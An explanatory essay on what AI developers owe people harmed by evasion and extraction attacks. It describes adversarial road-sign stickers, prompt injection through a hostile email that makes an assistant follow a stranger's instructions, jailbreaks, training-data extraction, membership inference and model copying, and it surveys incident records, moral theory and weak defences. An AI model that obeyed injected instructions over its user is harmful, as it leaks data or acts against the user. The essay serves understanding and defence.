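# What AI developers owe to people harmed by evasion and extraction attacks

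## Evasion and extraction attacks and the people they harm

An evasion attack is an input crafted to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system give a wrong or forbidden output. An extraction attack uses queries to obtain some of a model's training data or a copy of the model itself. Both work on systems already in use, and both often hurt people who had no part in the attack, such as the user of an assistant, a patient whose record went into a training set, or a passer-by at a road junction. What AI developers owe these people is a question of ethics and partly of law, and the answer depends on how the attacks work and whom they hurt.

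A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. The developer then releases the model for use on new inputs. The statistical regularities the model has learned work well on ordinary inputs, but they are not always the features a person would rely on, and an attacker can craft an input that exploits the difference.

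*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for naming these attacks. The current edition, from March 2025, separates predictive systems, which sort or score their inputs, from generative systems, which produce text, images and other content. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can do. Evasion and extraction attacks happen after release, unlike poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model during training. NIST uses "evasion" only for attacks on predictive systems, and lists jailbreaks and prompt injections, which target generative systems, under separate headings. A wider sense of the word that includes all of these suits questions of responsibility better, because in each case a hostile input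 makes a released system do something its developer did not intend.

### The altered road sign

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign". In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and got a classifier to return the wrong label, although a human driver could still read the signs. A self-driving car that relied on such a classifier could run a stop sign and injure someone who has never dealt with the carmaker. Tuovinen and Halunen's *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* opens with the same experiment, but cautions that criminals may not yet be using a weakness that researchers have demonstrated, and that press coverage tends to dwell on the worst case.

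Researchers call an input of this kind an adversarial example. To a computer the picture is a list of numbers, x, which records the brightness of each point. Write f for the model, so that f(x) is the label it returns, and y for the correct label. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, where ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε for an upper limit on that size. Depending on the measure, size can mean the biggest change to any single point, the number of altered points, or the overall distance between the two pictures. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label, t, the condition becomes f(x + d) = t. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the condition in nearly the same form. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would still give the old label, so the model's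 new answer is an error by the standard of the people who rely on it. Without the limit, an attacker could swap the picture of a stop sign for one of a speed limit sign, and the model would be right to change its answer.

Stickers are plainly visible, so they meet the limit only loosely, by covering part of the sign without changing its meaning. They also have to keep working as the camera's distance, angle and lighting change, which makes a physical attack harder than altering a digital file.

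In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to an input move the output most. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers, and has to search for a change that works, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An adversarial example built against one model also often works against another. Keeping a model secret therefore protects the people who depend on it less than one might expect, and no known defence stops every attack.

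Attackers outside the laboratory often use much cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring the images, without using optimisation.

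### The hostile email

Companies build assistants on large language models, which generate text in response to text. These assistants can summarise documents, search the web and send messages. Suppose a user asks one to summarise the morning's email. The software combines the standing instructions of the company that runs the assistant, the user's request and the emails into one text and passes it to the model. One email, from a stranger, contains a sentence worded as an instruction, for example to send confidential material elsewhere. The model has no separate channels for instructions and data, so its output may follow the stranger's sentence as if the user had written it. This attack is called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues compare the underlying flaw to one that has affected databases for decades.

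EchoLeak, from 2025, is a case of this kind. According to Comparitech's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The account does not describe an actual theft.

In NIST's terms this is an indirect prompt injection, because a third party plants the hostile text. In a direct prompting attack, the user is the attacker. A jailbreak is a direct attack that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. An indirect injection often harms the user, whereas any harm from a jailbreak usually falls on someone outside the conversation.

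The formula for adversarial examples only partly applies to language. Words can't be changed in small numerical steps, so the limit on changes has to concern meaning. Vassilev and colleagues describe chatbots that refused a request in plain English but complied when the forbidden word was drawn with keyboard characters, even though the two requests mean the same thing to a human reader.

### What an extraction attacker ends up with

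A language model can retain passages of its training text word for word. In training-data extraction, an attacker recovers such passages, for instance by supplying the opening words of a text and letting the model continue. Researchers have used this method to recover email addresses, phone numbers and locations, as well as fragments of *New York Times* articles, starting from a single sentence. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although the models sometimes attributed it to the wrong person. They also note that attackers who already know more can extract more. A person is therefore more exposed to a hostile acquaintance than to a stranger.

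Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest version works because models tend to make smaller errors on their training examples than on new ones. The attacker measures the model's error on the record and concludes that the record was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included can disclose their diagnosis.

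In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to reconstruct a typical member of one of its classes. The result resembles the training images without reproducing any of them. When each class is one person, as it can be in face recognition, the result is a likeness of that person.

Model extraction targets the model, not the data. The attacker either computes some of the parameters from the answers to well-chosen queries, or trains another model on the answers until it performs similarly. Developers often call the second method a distillation attack when someone uses it on a large language model without permission. Attackers cannot make an exact copy, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but a model that performs about as well can serve many of the same purposes. Researchers have recovered one layer of parameters from commercial language models.

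*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, matches the common names of attacks to NIST's codes. The table uses these matches and lists jailbreaks and hostile emails on separate lines.

| Attack | What the attacker ends up with | NIST heading and code |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A wrong answer from a predictive system | Evasion (022), black-box evasion (025) |
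| Jailbreak | An output the developer meant to block | Prompt injection (018) |
| Hostile text in an email or web page | Some control over another person's assistant | Indirect prompt injection (015) |
| Training-data extraction | Actual text, images or facts from the training data | Data extraction (038) |
| Membership inference | A yes or no about one record | Membership inference (033) |
| Model inversion | A likeness of a typical member of a class | Reconstruction (032) |
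| Model extraction | A similar model, or knowledge of the parameters | Model extraction (031) |

Some of the codes overlap. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" have separate codes but describe identical attacks with different objectives. They prefer to sort attacks by technique, and arrive at eleven types. Both schemes describe what happens to the system and neither sorts attacks by victim, though the same attack can hurt very different people.

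### Who gets hurt

Several organisations usually stand between a model and the people it affects. The developer trains or adapts the model and releases it. The deployer puts a system built on the model to use with real people, as a bank does when it runs a chatbot on another company's model. The user works with the system. A data subject is anyone whose personal data the model or its operator holds, even if that person has never used the model. An affected person is anyone harmed by an attack they did not carry out, whether they are a user, a data subject or neither. One company may be both developer and deployer, but often many companies build products on one developer's model, and a weakness in that model can affect the users of all those products.

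The user is the most direct victim of prompt injection. Researchers have shown that planted text can make an assistant give false summaries, hide certain sources or repeat information the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same method to recommend fraudulent products or send users to fake login pages. An agent, which is an assistant that can act on its own, may carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. In all these cases, the attacker exploits the user's trust in the product.

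Evasion of a filter or a sensor tends to hurt third parties. The altered road sign endangers pedestrians and other drivers. A message that slips past a spam filter reaches someone who may not know that the filter uses machine learning. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me, which several US state agencies used for unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks. Some attackers wore masks or used deepfakes, and others presented images or videos of other people. They were trying to claim benefits fraudulently, at public expense. The attempts also involved the people in those images and videos, who may never have had any contact with ID.me.

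The data subject is in the weakest position to prevent an extraction attack. Developers train generative models on text and images from across the internet, so a person's phone number on an old web page may end up in a model they have never heard of. They cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer product, because a model can contain their data even if they never use it. Authors are in a similar position when the extracted text is their work, although the harm to them is loss of control over a publication, not loss of privacy.

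Copying a model can harm both the copy's customers and the original's. People who buy the copy get a product that is at best as good as the original, as Raff and colleagues observe, and they have no dealings with the developer who tested the original. The original's customers are at risk because an attacker can use a copy to practice evasion attacks in private. Researchers did this to the company ProofPoint by training their own version of its email protection model and using what they learned from it to get past the real system. Vassilev and colleagues describe no criminal use of the method, but it shows how an extraction attack on a company can lead to an evasion attack on the people who rely on its product.

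The developer is also a victim. It may lose the value of costly training, the confidentiality of its prompts, and some of its reputation. Raff and colleagues take the company's point of view. They measure its exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by the attack's cost, and advise most companies against paying for models that resist adversarial examples. This calculation is sensible for a business, but it includes the losses of a pedestrian or a data subject only so far as they come back to the company as liability or bad publicity. Tuovinen and Halunen notice the same gap between AI ethics guidelines, which treat security mainly as something the deployer owes to the people its system affects, and deployers, who have traditionally understood it as protecting their own assets.

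### How much harm is on record

Tuovinen and Halunen tried to establish how often attacks on AI had done real damage. In November 2023 they searched six public databases. Four collect AI incidents or weaknesses: the AIAAIC repository, with about 1,400 entries, the AI Incident Database, with about 650, the AI Vulnerability Database, with fewer than 50, and the "Where in the World is AI?" map. The other two, a US government catalogue of exploited software flaws and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, cover cybersecurity more broadly. To count as fully relevant, an entry had to rest on a reliable report of a real event, involve deliberate exploitation of a weakness, include demonstrable harm, and concern a weakness in the AI component itself, not the ordinary software around it.

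Six incidents met all four criteria. Another 27 fully met three and partly met the fourth. Most of these 27 were demonstrations by people without malicious intent. A further 8 might have been relevant, but the databases included too little detail to tell. None of the incidents in these three groups came from the two cybersecurity databases.

Four of the six are evasion attacks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people made small changes to false posts so that Facebook's filters would miss them. A coordinated group uploaded many versions of a video of a suicide to TikTok, and some got past the platform's moderation. In China, fraudsters defeated the face recognition protecting a local government tax system and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Twitter users injected prompts into an automated account belonging to the site remoteli.io and made it follow arbitrary instructions, which seems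 to have done little harm to anyone but its owner. None of the six is an extraction attack. In the other two incidents, internet users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through hostile conversation, and someone planted malicious code in a component of PyTorch, a library for building AI models. In the Facebook and TikTok cases, the victims were ordinary users who saw disinformation or traumatic footage that a filter should have stopped.

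A total of six may simply mean that such attacks were rare, and Tuovinen and Halunen think they probably were, compared with ordinary cybercrime. They also give reasons to expect an undercount. An organisation may conceal an attack to protect its reputation. Reports may be in security firms' internal files, or on websites that none of the databases covers. A keyword search misses entries that don't use the expected words. Self-driving cars also attract far more attention than most other systems.

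One case suggests that the undercount is real. In 2022, US federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs and fake driver's licences to get through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. If their account is right, the case appears to meet all four criteria, yet it is not among the six. Extraction attacks are probably even harder to count. Fraud leaves money missing from someone's accounts, but people aren't notified when a model discloses their address to a stranger, and the queries may look like normal use.

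Writing in 2025, Raff and colleagues were more sceptical about the published record. They reviewed well-known "real-world" cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and argued that many were tests by academics or security researchers, with no malicious attacker and no victim. They also called model theft unrealistic. Fully copying a translation service, for example, would mean repeating the attack for more than 5,000 language pairs, so a thief might as well build a new service. This argument is weaker against an attacker who wants only one language pair, or who wants the copy for rehearsal. They also excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Tay. That makes sense for a study of automated methods, but an account of harm should include such attacks, because an attack's sophistication makes no difference to the victim. The cropped phishing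 images and the fraudster's wigs were both simple attacks of this kind.

More recent figures are higher, but they count AI incidents of every kind, including malfunctions, and do not isolate attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. Stanford HAI cautions that the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports automatically in several languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. The rise in recorded incidents could reflect more attacks, but also wider use of AI and closer reporting.

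Most documented cases from the same years involve prompt injection. Besides EchoLeak, Comparitech lists a 2025 weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, that could let an attacker run code on a developer's machine by hiding text in a software project's comments. It also lists a 2026 supply-chain attack involving two AI agents, Cline and OpenClaw.

Google researchers looked for attempted attacks, rather than victims, by searching Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They had a language model judge the intent of each passage, then checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was mild: pranks that change an assistant's tone, notes from site owners on how to summarise a page, and attempts to have assistants promote one business over others. A small number of injections were meant to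 steal data, and some were meant to delete the files on a user's machine, though these looked like experiments and were unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could not cover private email, the route used in EchoLeak.

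## Why a developer may owe something to people an attacker harms

When an attack hurts someone, the attacker is plainly to blame. It is less obvious that the developer owes the victim anything, since it neither wanted the attack nor carried it out. The case for saying that it does has five premises:

1. Releasing the system exposes people to a risk they did not face before.
2. The developer can foresee that someone will attack the system.
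3. The developer can lower the risk at reasonable cost.
4. Most of the people at risk cannot protect themselves.
5. The attacker's choice to attack does not cancel the developer's duty.

If all five hold, the developer owes these people a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Someone may still be hurt even if the developer takes every precaution it owes, and the risk that remains after those precautions is called residual risk.

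Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) apply the idea to AI agents in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. They start from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a British case that became the foundation of negligence law. It requires people to take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone so directly affected by an act that the person acting ought to have them in mind. Clatterbuck and colleagues find this reasoning persuasive in morals as well as in law, but they think agents complicate it. A maker of bicycle helmets only has to make sure that the helmet protects the head, whereas an agent does harm through decisions it makes on the user's behalf, which puts the developer one step further from the injury. An attack puts the developer another step away from it.

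### Is the risk new?

Prompt injection fits the first premise well. Before assistants could read and send email, a stranger could not get a user's files forwarded by sending a message unless the user acted on it. Other cases are less clear. When a message evades a spam filter, its reader is in roughly the same position as with no filter, unless the filter had made them less careful. A self-driving car may injure fewer people than human drivers do but still misread an altered sign that any human driver would have understood. Pedestrians then face a new kind of risk even though their total risk falls. Someone whose phone number was already on a public web page has lost less privacy than someone whose medical record went into a training set, although the model may still reproduce the number after the page is gone.

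The premise is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about kinds of risk. Lower total risk is a good reason to release a system, but it doesn't excuse a developer from dealing with a danger the system has introduced if they could easily reduce it.

A developer might also say that a rival would have released a similar system anyway. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, answers this kind of defence with an example. If Jill shoots Bob, she harms him even if Andy's bullet would have hit him had hers missed, because what someone else would have done does not change what she did.

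### What a developer can foresee

*Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp.* (1970), a case about an apartment building, is a useful test of the other premises. When Sarah Kline moved into the building of about 585 apartments in Washington in 1959, a doorman guarded the main entrance around the clock and staff watched the lobby. By mid-1966 the doorman was gone, the lobby desk was often empty and one side entrance was often left unlocked all night, even though assaults and robberies in the hallways were increasing. Kline had urged the landlord to secure the building. That November an intruder attacked and robbed her just outside her apartment, two months after a similar attack on another tenant. The trial court ruled that a landlord has no duty to protect tenants from criminals, but the D.C. Circuit reversed.

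A New Jersey court had pointed out that anyone can foresee crime anywhere. If that were enough to create a duty, every shop would need a private police force and every motorist an armed guard. The D.C. Circuit agreed that a mere possibility of crime is not enough, and asked whether the attacks were "probable and predictable". The landlord knew that attacks in Kline's building were both.

By this standard, a developer can foresee prompt injection against an assistant that reads email or web pages. Researchers have published many such attacks, and Google has found real attempts on public websites. Jailbreaks are at least as predictable. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, lists some of the evidence. In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues designed attacks that worked on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests put to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. In 2025 Cisco researchers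 reported that every attack they tried on DeepSeek R1 succeeded. These models are now old, but every later developer has had notice of the risk. The altered road sign is a weaker case because, although the experiment is famous, there is little public evidence that criminals have copied it. A carmaker may still have to guard against it, since a crash could be severe enough to justify precautions even if an attack is unlikely.

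*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a difficulty for this premise known as the responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for cases in which a machine acts in ways its manufacturer could not foresee, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Krook lists prompt injection among the reasons an agent may depart from its user's instructions. However, a developer can foresee that some sentence will hijack its agent, even if it cannot predict which one. Kline's landlord was held liable even though it did not know who would attack her or when.

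Ignorance is also a poor excuse when the developer could have found out. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a driver who knows the car's brakes are bad is reckless, and one who has never had them checked is negligent. They conclude that developers have a duty to test agents extensively before release and to give users the results.

### Who can prevent the harm

Kline could have fitted a heavier lock to her own door, but neither she nor the police could guard the garage, patrol the hallways or staff the front desk. The court gave the duty to the landlord because only the landlord had the power to act. It found the same pattern in the duties that innkeepers owe guests, schools owe pupils and hospitals owe patients. In each relationship, one side gives up some of its ability to protect itself by submitting to the other's control.

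People who use AI systems are in a similar position. As Krook notes, the developer defines what an agent can do and sets its safeguards. The user of an email assistant can keep it out of their inbox or approve each message before it goes out, but can't change how the model treats an instruction hidden in a stranger's email. A data subject has even less control, and a pedestrian has none over the car. The premise is weaker for a large company with its own security staff, which can test a product before adopting it and restrict what it may do. Such a company may be a deployer with duties of its own, and dividing those duties among several firms is a separate problem.

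The comparison with the landlord is least exact on cost. Locks and doormen are familiar and work reasonably well, whereas no known defence stops every evasion attack. But the third premise requires only that precautions reduce the risk. For example, a developer can limit what an assistant may do without asking, so that a successful injection does less damage. How much the developer must spend depends on how the cost of each precaution compares with the risk. The D.C. Circuit likewise required only measures within the landlord's power that could reasonably be expected to help, not complete safety.

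The court also accepted that tenants would pay for better security through higher rents. It did not see this as a reason against the duty, because tenants without protection already suffer thefts and injuries and pay for insurance. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's customers, but not to a pedestrian, who may be injured because a system is weak and gets nothing from its lower price.

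### The attacker's free choice

The best-known argument against the fifth premise comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In their view, when one person creates a situation and another makes a "free, deliberate, and informed" decision to exploit it, the first is normally no longer responsible for the result. Hart and Honoré based this rule on the everyday distinction between causes and mere conditions, as Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*. For instance, people name a dropped match, not the oxygen in the air, as the cause of a house fire. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology to argue that people do judge causes in the way Hart and Honoré described, giving special weight to abnormal events and voluntary choices.

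Someone who plants hostile text in an email acts freely, knows what they are doing and intends to exploit a weakness. On Hart and Honoré's view, the attacker is the cause of the harm, and the developer's model is only a condition, like the oxygen in a fire.

Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, shows that the courts do not apply this principle consistently. In one case, a gunman used a hostage as a shield, and a police officer's shot killed the hostage. The officer's act was voluntary enough for a finding of civil negligence, but the gunman was still causally responsible for the death. Du Bois-Pedain prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which the more a later act could be expected, the less it breaks the link between the earlier act and the harm. Attacks on a popular assistant are highly predictable, so on this account they do little to break the link between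 the developer's actions and the harm that follows.

On Feinberg's account, the first person's responsibility also depends on how strong a push they gave the second. If a slight stimulus was enough, most of the explanation lies with the second person, and a fraudster who is already looking for vulnerable assistants needs little encouragement. Courts are also readier to hold the first person responsible for an outcome they intended, and a developer does not intend the attack. The developer is therefore one of the people responsible, but not the main one.

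A developer can be responsible for a harm even if the attacker is fully responsible for it. Some people object that the attacker's full responsibility leaves none for the developer, but this treats responsibility as a fixed sum, in which a larger share for one person means a smaller share for another. Philosophers call this the pie fallacy. If a night guard falls asleep and a thief empties the warehouse, neither is less at fault because of the other. The guard would have failed just as badly if a fire had destroyed the goods. Each person's responsibility depends on their own conduct, what they could have known and how their conduct contributed to the loss. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum, because the payments should add up to the size of the loss.

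Hart and Honoré's principle also concerns who caused a harm that has already happened, whereas a duty of care applies beforehand. A lock on a lobby door exists to keep out people who freely choose to come in and rob the tenants. If their choice cancelled the landlord's duty to fit the lock, no landlord could have such a duty. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged the general rule that private persons need not protect others from criminals, and listed reasons for it, including the idea that the crime supersedes earlier causes. But it found that these reasons did not apply to a landlord who knew of the attacks and controlled the hallways. The court wrote that such a landlord is "no insurer of his tenants' safety", but it held that he had some duty to protect them.

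Kline had a lease, however, whereas a pedestrian has no contract with a carmaker. The same opinion mentions a closer parallel for people outside any contract, *Gaither v. Myers* (1968), in which the court had held that a driver who leaves the keys in a car may be liable if a thief takes it and injures someone. The driver's fault is making a dangerous thing easy to misuse, and the injured person can be a stranger. A developer whose model is easy to jailbreak is open to a similar complaint.

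At least one company has accepted responsibility for a flaw that someone exploited on purpose. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a customer who manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering a new car for $1. The dealership did not have to honour the offer, but Fullpath, which designed the chatbot, took responsibility for the flaw.

### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Even if the developer has a duty, it may be weak. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so that people must give up more to avoid injuring a stranger than to rescue one. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, generally reject this distinction, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes. It is also unclear whether a developer whose system is attacked does harm or allows it.

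Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland have proposed a third category, enabling harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains it with three cases about a cart that rolls down a hill and injures a man called Bill:

- **Push:** Sue pushes the cart, and so does harm.
- **Stay Back:** The cart is already rolling. Sue could put a rock in its path but doesn't, and so allows harm.
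- **Remove:** A rock is about to stop the cart. Sue takes the rock away, and so enables harm.

In Push, Sue acts, and an unbroken causal process runs from her action to the injury. In Stay Back, she takes no relevant action, and there is no such process. In Remove, she acts, but no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill. People agree about Push and Stay Back but disagree about Remove, and they are more inclined to say that Sue does harm in Remove if she knew what would happen and could easily have left the rock alone. Barry and Øverland conclude that someone who enables harm must sacrifice more to protect the victim than someone who merely allows harm, but less than someone who does harm. Barry's reason is that victims can tell the enabler they would have been fine had the enabler not been around.

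The developer's position depends on the attack. A company that replaces human moderators with a filter that is easier to fool resembles Sue when she removes the rock. A developer whose jailbroken model gives a criminal help he could not get elsewhere is closer to one of Barry's own examples, a country that sells arms to a regime that terrorises its people. Barry regards knowingly supplying the means of harm as a particularly serious way of contributing to it. The comparison is harsh on most developers, who serve millions of harmless customers and know only that some unidentified users will misuse the model. The self-driving car is the hardest case to classify, because the developer's own product strikes the pedestrian and it is not obvious that a sticker on a sign interrupts the process that leads from the developer to the injury.

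Philosophers also disagree about how serious enabling is. Woollard counts all enabling as allowing, but argues that removing a barrier sometimes counts as doing harm. If a boulder is rolling towards Victor and Bob drives away Victor's own car, which would have stopped it, Bob harms Victor, because Victor was entitled to that protection. By the same reasoning, switching off a safeguard the user had chosen in an update is worse than failing to add a new one. In *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues that enabling is harder to justify than allowing, partly because people act on reasonable beliefs that certain obstacles to harm will stay in place. A customer who connects a bank account to an assistant because of its advertised safeguards relies on such an obstacle.

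The developer's position changes again if it discovers a weakness and leaves the system running. *Letting Climate Change* discusses cases of "letting oneself do harm", in which people fail to stop a harm that their own earlier conduct set in motion. The article treats these as unusual cases of allowing harm that need a further argument about the importance of a person's own agency. In such a case, the developer bears more responsibility than an outsider who notices the same weakness.

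The LessWrong essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that distinctions of this kind don't matter in the right way to the people who suffer. Someone whose savings are stolen does lose just as much when the developer only enabled the theft. But the distinction is more useful for deciding how much the developer must sacrifice to prevent such losses. It seems reasonable to ask more of a company that created the danger than of a stranger who could have helped.

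### Vulnerability, reasonable rejection and results

The five premises do not explain why a developer should care about people at risk. Three moral theories offer an explanation, but they give different answers in some of the most important cases.

Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities towards those who are particularly vulnerable to their choices or dependent on them, even without a promise or contract. He explains professional responsibilities the same way, deriving a doctor's duties from the patient's dependence. The account fits data subjects well, since they depend on the developer's choices and have agreed to nothing.

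Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a principle is justified only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one by one rather than adding them together. If a principle let developers skip a cheap precaution that would prevent serious injuries, the people at risk would have a much stronger objection to it than a developer would have to paying for the precaution. But developers can object to principles too. Robert Jubb has sketched a contractualist framework in which people should have as much control over their liabilities as is compatible with the same control for others. That favours a duty to take precautions over an open-ended duty to answer for every attack, because a developer can control its precautions but not the attackers.

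A consequentialist would add up all the benefits and harms, and say the developer should take a precaution when it does more good than any other use of the same effort. Goodin's theory may be compatible with this view. Murakami's Japanese study of Goodin's utilitarian theory of responsibility presents the duty to help vulnerable people as based on consequentialist principles. If that is right, vulnerability is mainly a practical guide to who should protect whom.

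For Goodin, a developer's duty does not depend on whether the tool is free, because a person who depends on a free assistant is as vulnerable as a paying customer. A contractualist might ask less of a volunteer who publishes a small program, since the burden on the volunteer would be heavy. A large company that gives its assistant away to gain users does not have that excuse. A consequentialist might accept weaker protection if a stricter duty would make the tool too expensive to keep offering, because some of its users could not afford another.

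In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. The developer can then no longer repair every copy or cut off an attacker. On Goodin's account, the duty falls mainly on the decision to release, while people still depend on the developer's choice. It later shifts towards those who run the copies. A consequentialist may approve the release if the total benefit to researchers and small businesses is large enough, even if a few people suffer badly. A contractualist cannot justify it simply by adding up many small benefits, because they must compare each victim's objection with the objections of other individuals.

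The two views also differ if equally capable open models already exist. To a consequentialist, one more release then adds little harm, so there is less reason to hold it back. On Barry's view of contribution, the developer may still be responsible. If ten people separately pour waste into a river and any five loads would have been enough to poison someone downstream, all ten are responsible, although the person would still have been poisoned if any one of them had held back.

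Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A contractualist would ask for something similar on a pedestrian's behalf. The pedestrian may have to accept some risk from cars in general, because they also benefit from deliveries, ambulances and their own journeys. It is harder to say what a person gains from a model that memorised their address. Taken strictly, Hansson's test would rule out many systems whose benefits go entirely to other people. Consequentialism has the opposite problem, since it can allow a serious risk to a few bystanders for the convenience of many users. Goodin's principle protects bystanders whether or not they gain anything, but it gives less guidance on how much risk is too much.

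Under all three theories, a developer acts wrongly if it ignores a precaution that takes little money or effort and guards against a likely and serious attack. The contractualist view best explains why a harmed bystander has a complaint of their own, beyond adding to the total harm. This view is harder to apply when the benefits are also serious, as with a medical model that may save some patients while exposing the records of others.

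### Whether accepting the terms is consent

Unlike pedestrians and data subjects, users have usually agreed to terms of service. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that a user who makes an informed choice takes some responsibility for the risk. They have in mind a menu of agents with different attitudes to risk, each with a published track record, much as American employers must give staff the past returns of the funds in a retirement plan.

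Clicking "I agree" is usually a much less informed and less free choice. Users can easily accept long terms without reading them, and they can't learn how often a hostile email succeeds from a general warning that an assistant may make mistakes. People who do read the terms can often only accept them or go without the product. An employee may not even be able to go without it if the company has already installed the assistant.

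A warning can still matter morally. Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* examines what a person's opportunities to choose can justify, using a case in which public officials have to move hazardous material to a safe place. Suppose the officials tell residents to stay indoors, and one goes out to watch. That resident has a weaker complaint than someone who had no warning, because the warning offered a real chance to avoid the danger. But it would not excuse the officials for transporting the material in an open truck when they could have covered it. Similarly, an AI developer that tells users not to connect a new agent to their bank account has given them something useful, provided the agent still works without the account, but the warning does not excuse the developer for leaving out ordinary safeguards.

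A user who accepts the terms therefore most plausibly consents only to residual risk, meaning the risk of attacks that reasonable precautions fail to stop, and does not excuse the developer from taking those precautions. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak that supports this distinction. A carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but needs nobody's permission to repair them and arrive late. The safer choice is the default unless people have clearly permitted someone to take a risk on their behalf.

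Clatterbuck and colleagues are not fully convinced by this asymmetry, since people can also complain about losing a chance of something good. An assistant that refuses to open any email from a stranger would be safe from many injections but useless to a shopkeeper. This is a reason to let informed users choose their settings, but accepting a general clause in the terms doesn't count as making that choice.

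A contract can even add to what the stronger party owes. In Kline's case, the court read the lease as implying a promise to maintain roughly the level of security the building had when she moved in. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a person who misses a meeting because a scheduling app failed can reasonably feel betrayed by its maker, who knew that people would depend on it. A developer that advertises an assistant as secure likewise encourages people to depend on it, and a disclaimer in the terms does not cancel that encouragement.

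Users can accept the risk of an attack only for themselves. An inbox contains other people's messages, and the senders have not agreed to let an assistant read them, or to the risk that an attacker will make it pass them on. A doctor who accepts the terms of a transcription service cannot accept the risk of a leak on behalf of patients who have never heard of the service. Because these people did not choose the risk, the developer has to justify it to them by the precautions it took and by what they themselves stand to gain.

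## How much protection against evasion is owed when no defence is complete

A duty to take reasonable precautions leaves open how many precautions are enough. No defence against evasion is complete, so a developer could always add another layer, but each layer costs money and may make the system less useful. Deciding where the developer may stop requires knowing how well the defences work and having some way to compare the harm they prevent with their cost and any loss of usefulness.

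### How well defences work now

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim in a given test. The simplest tests run a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds and keeps revising the attack, as a determined criminal would.

Fixed and adaptive tests of the same defence can give very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, re-examined a defence against prompt injection that had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, and found a rate of 96% under adaptive attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight published defences. The paper adds that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed test is typically not measurably harder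 for an adaptive attacker to evade.

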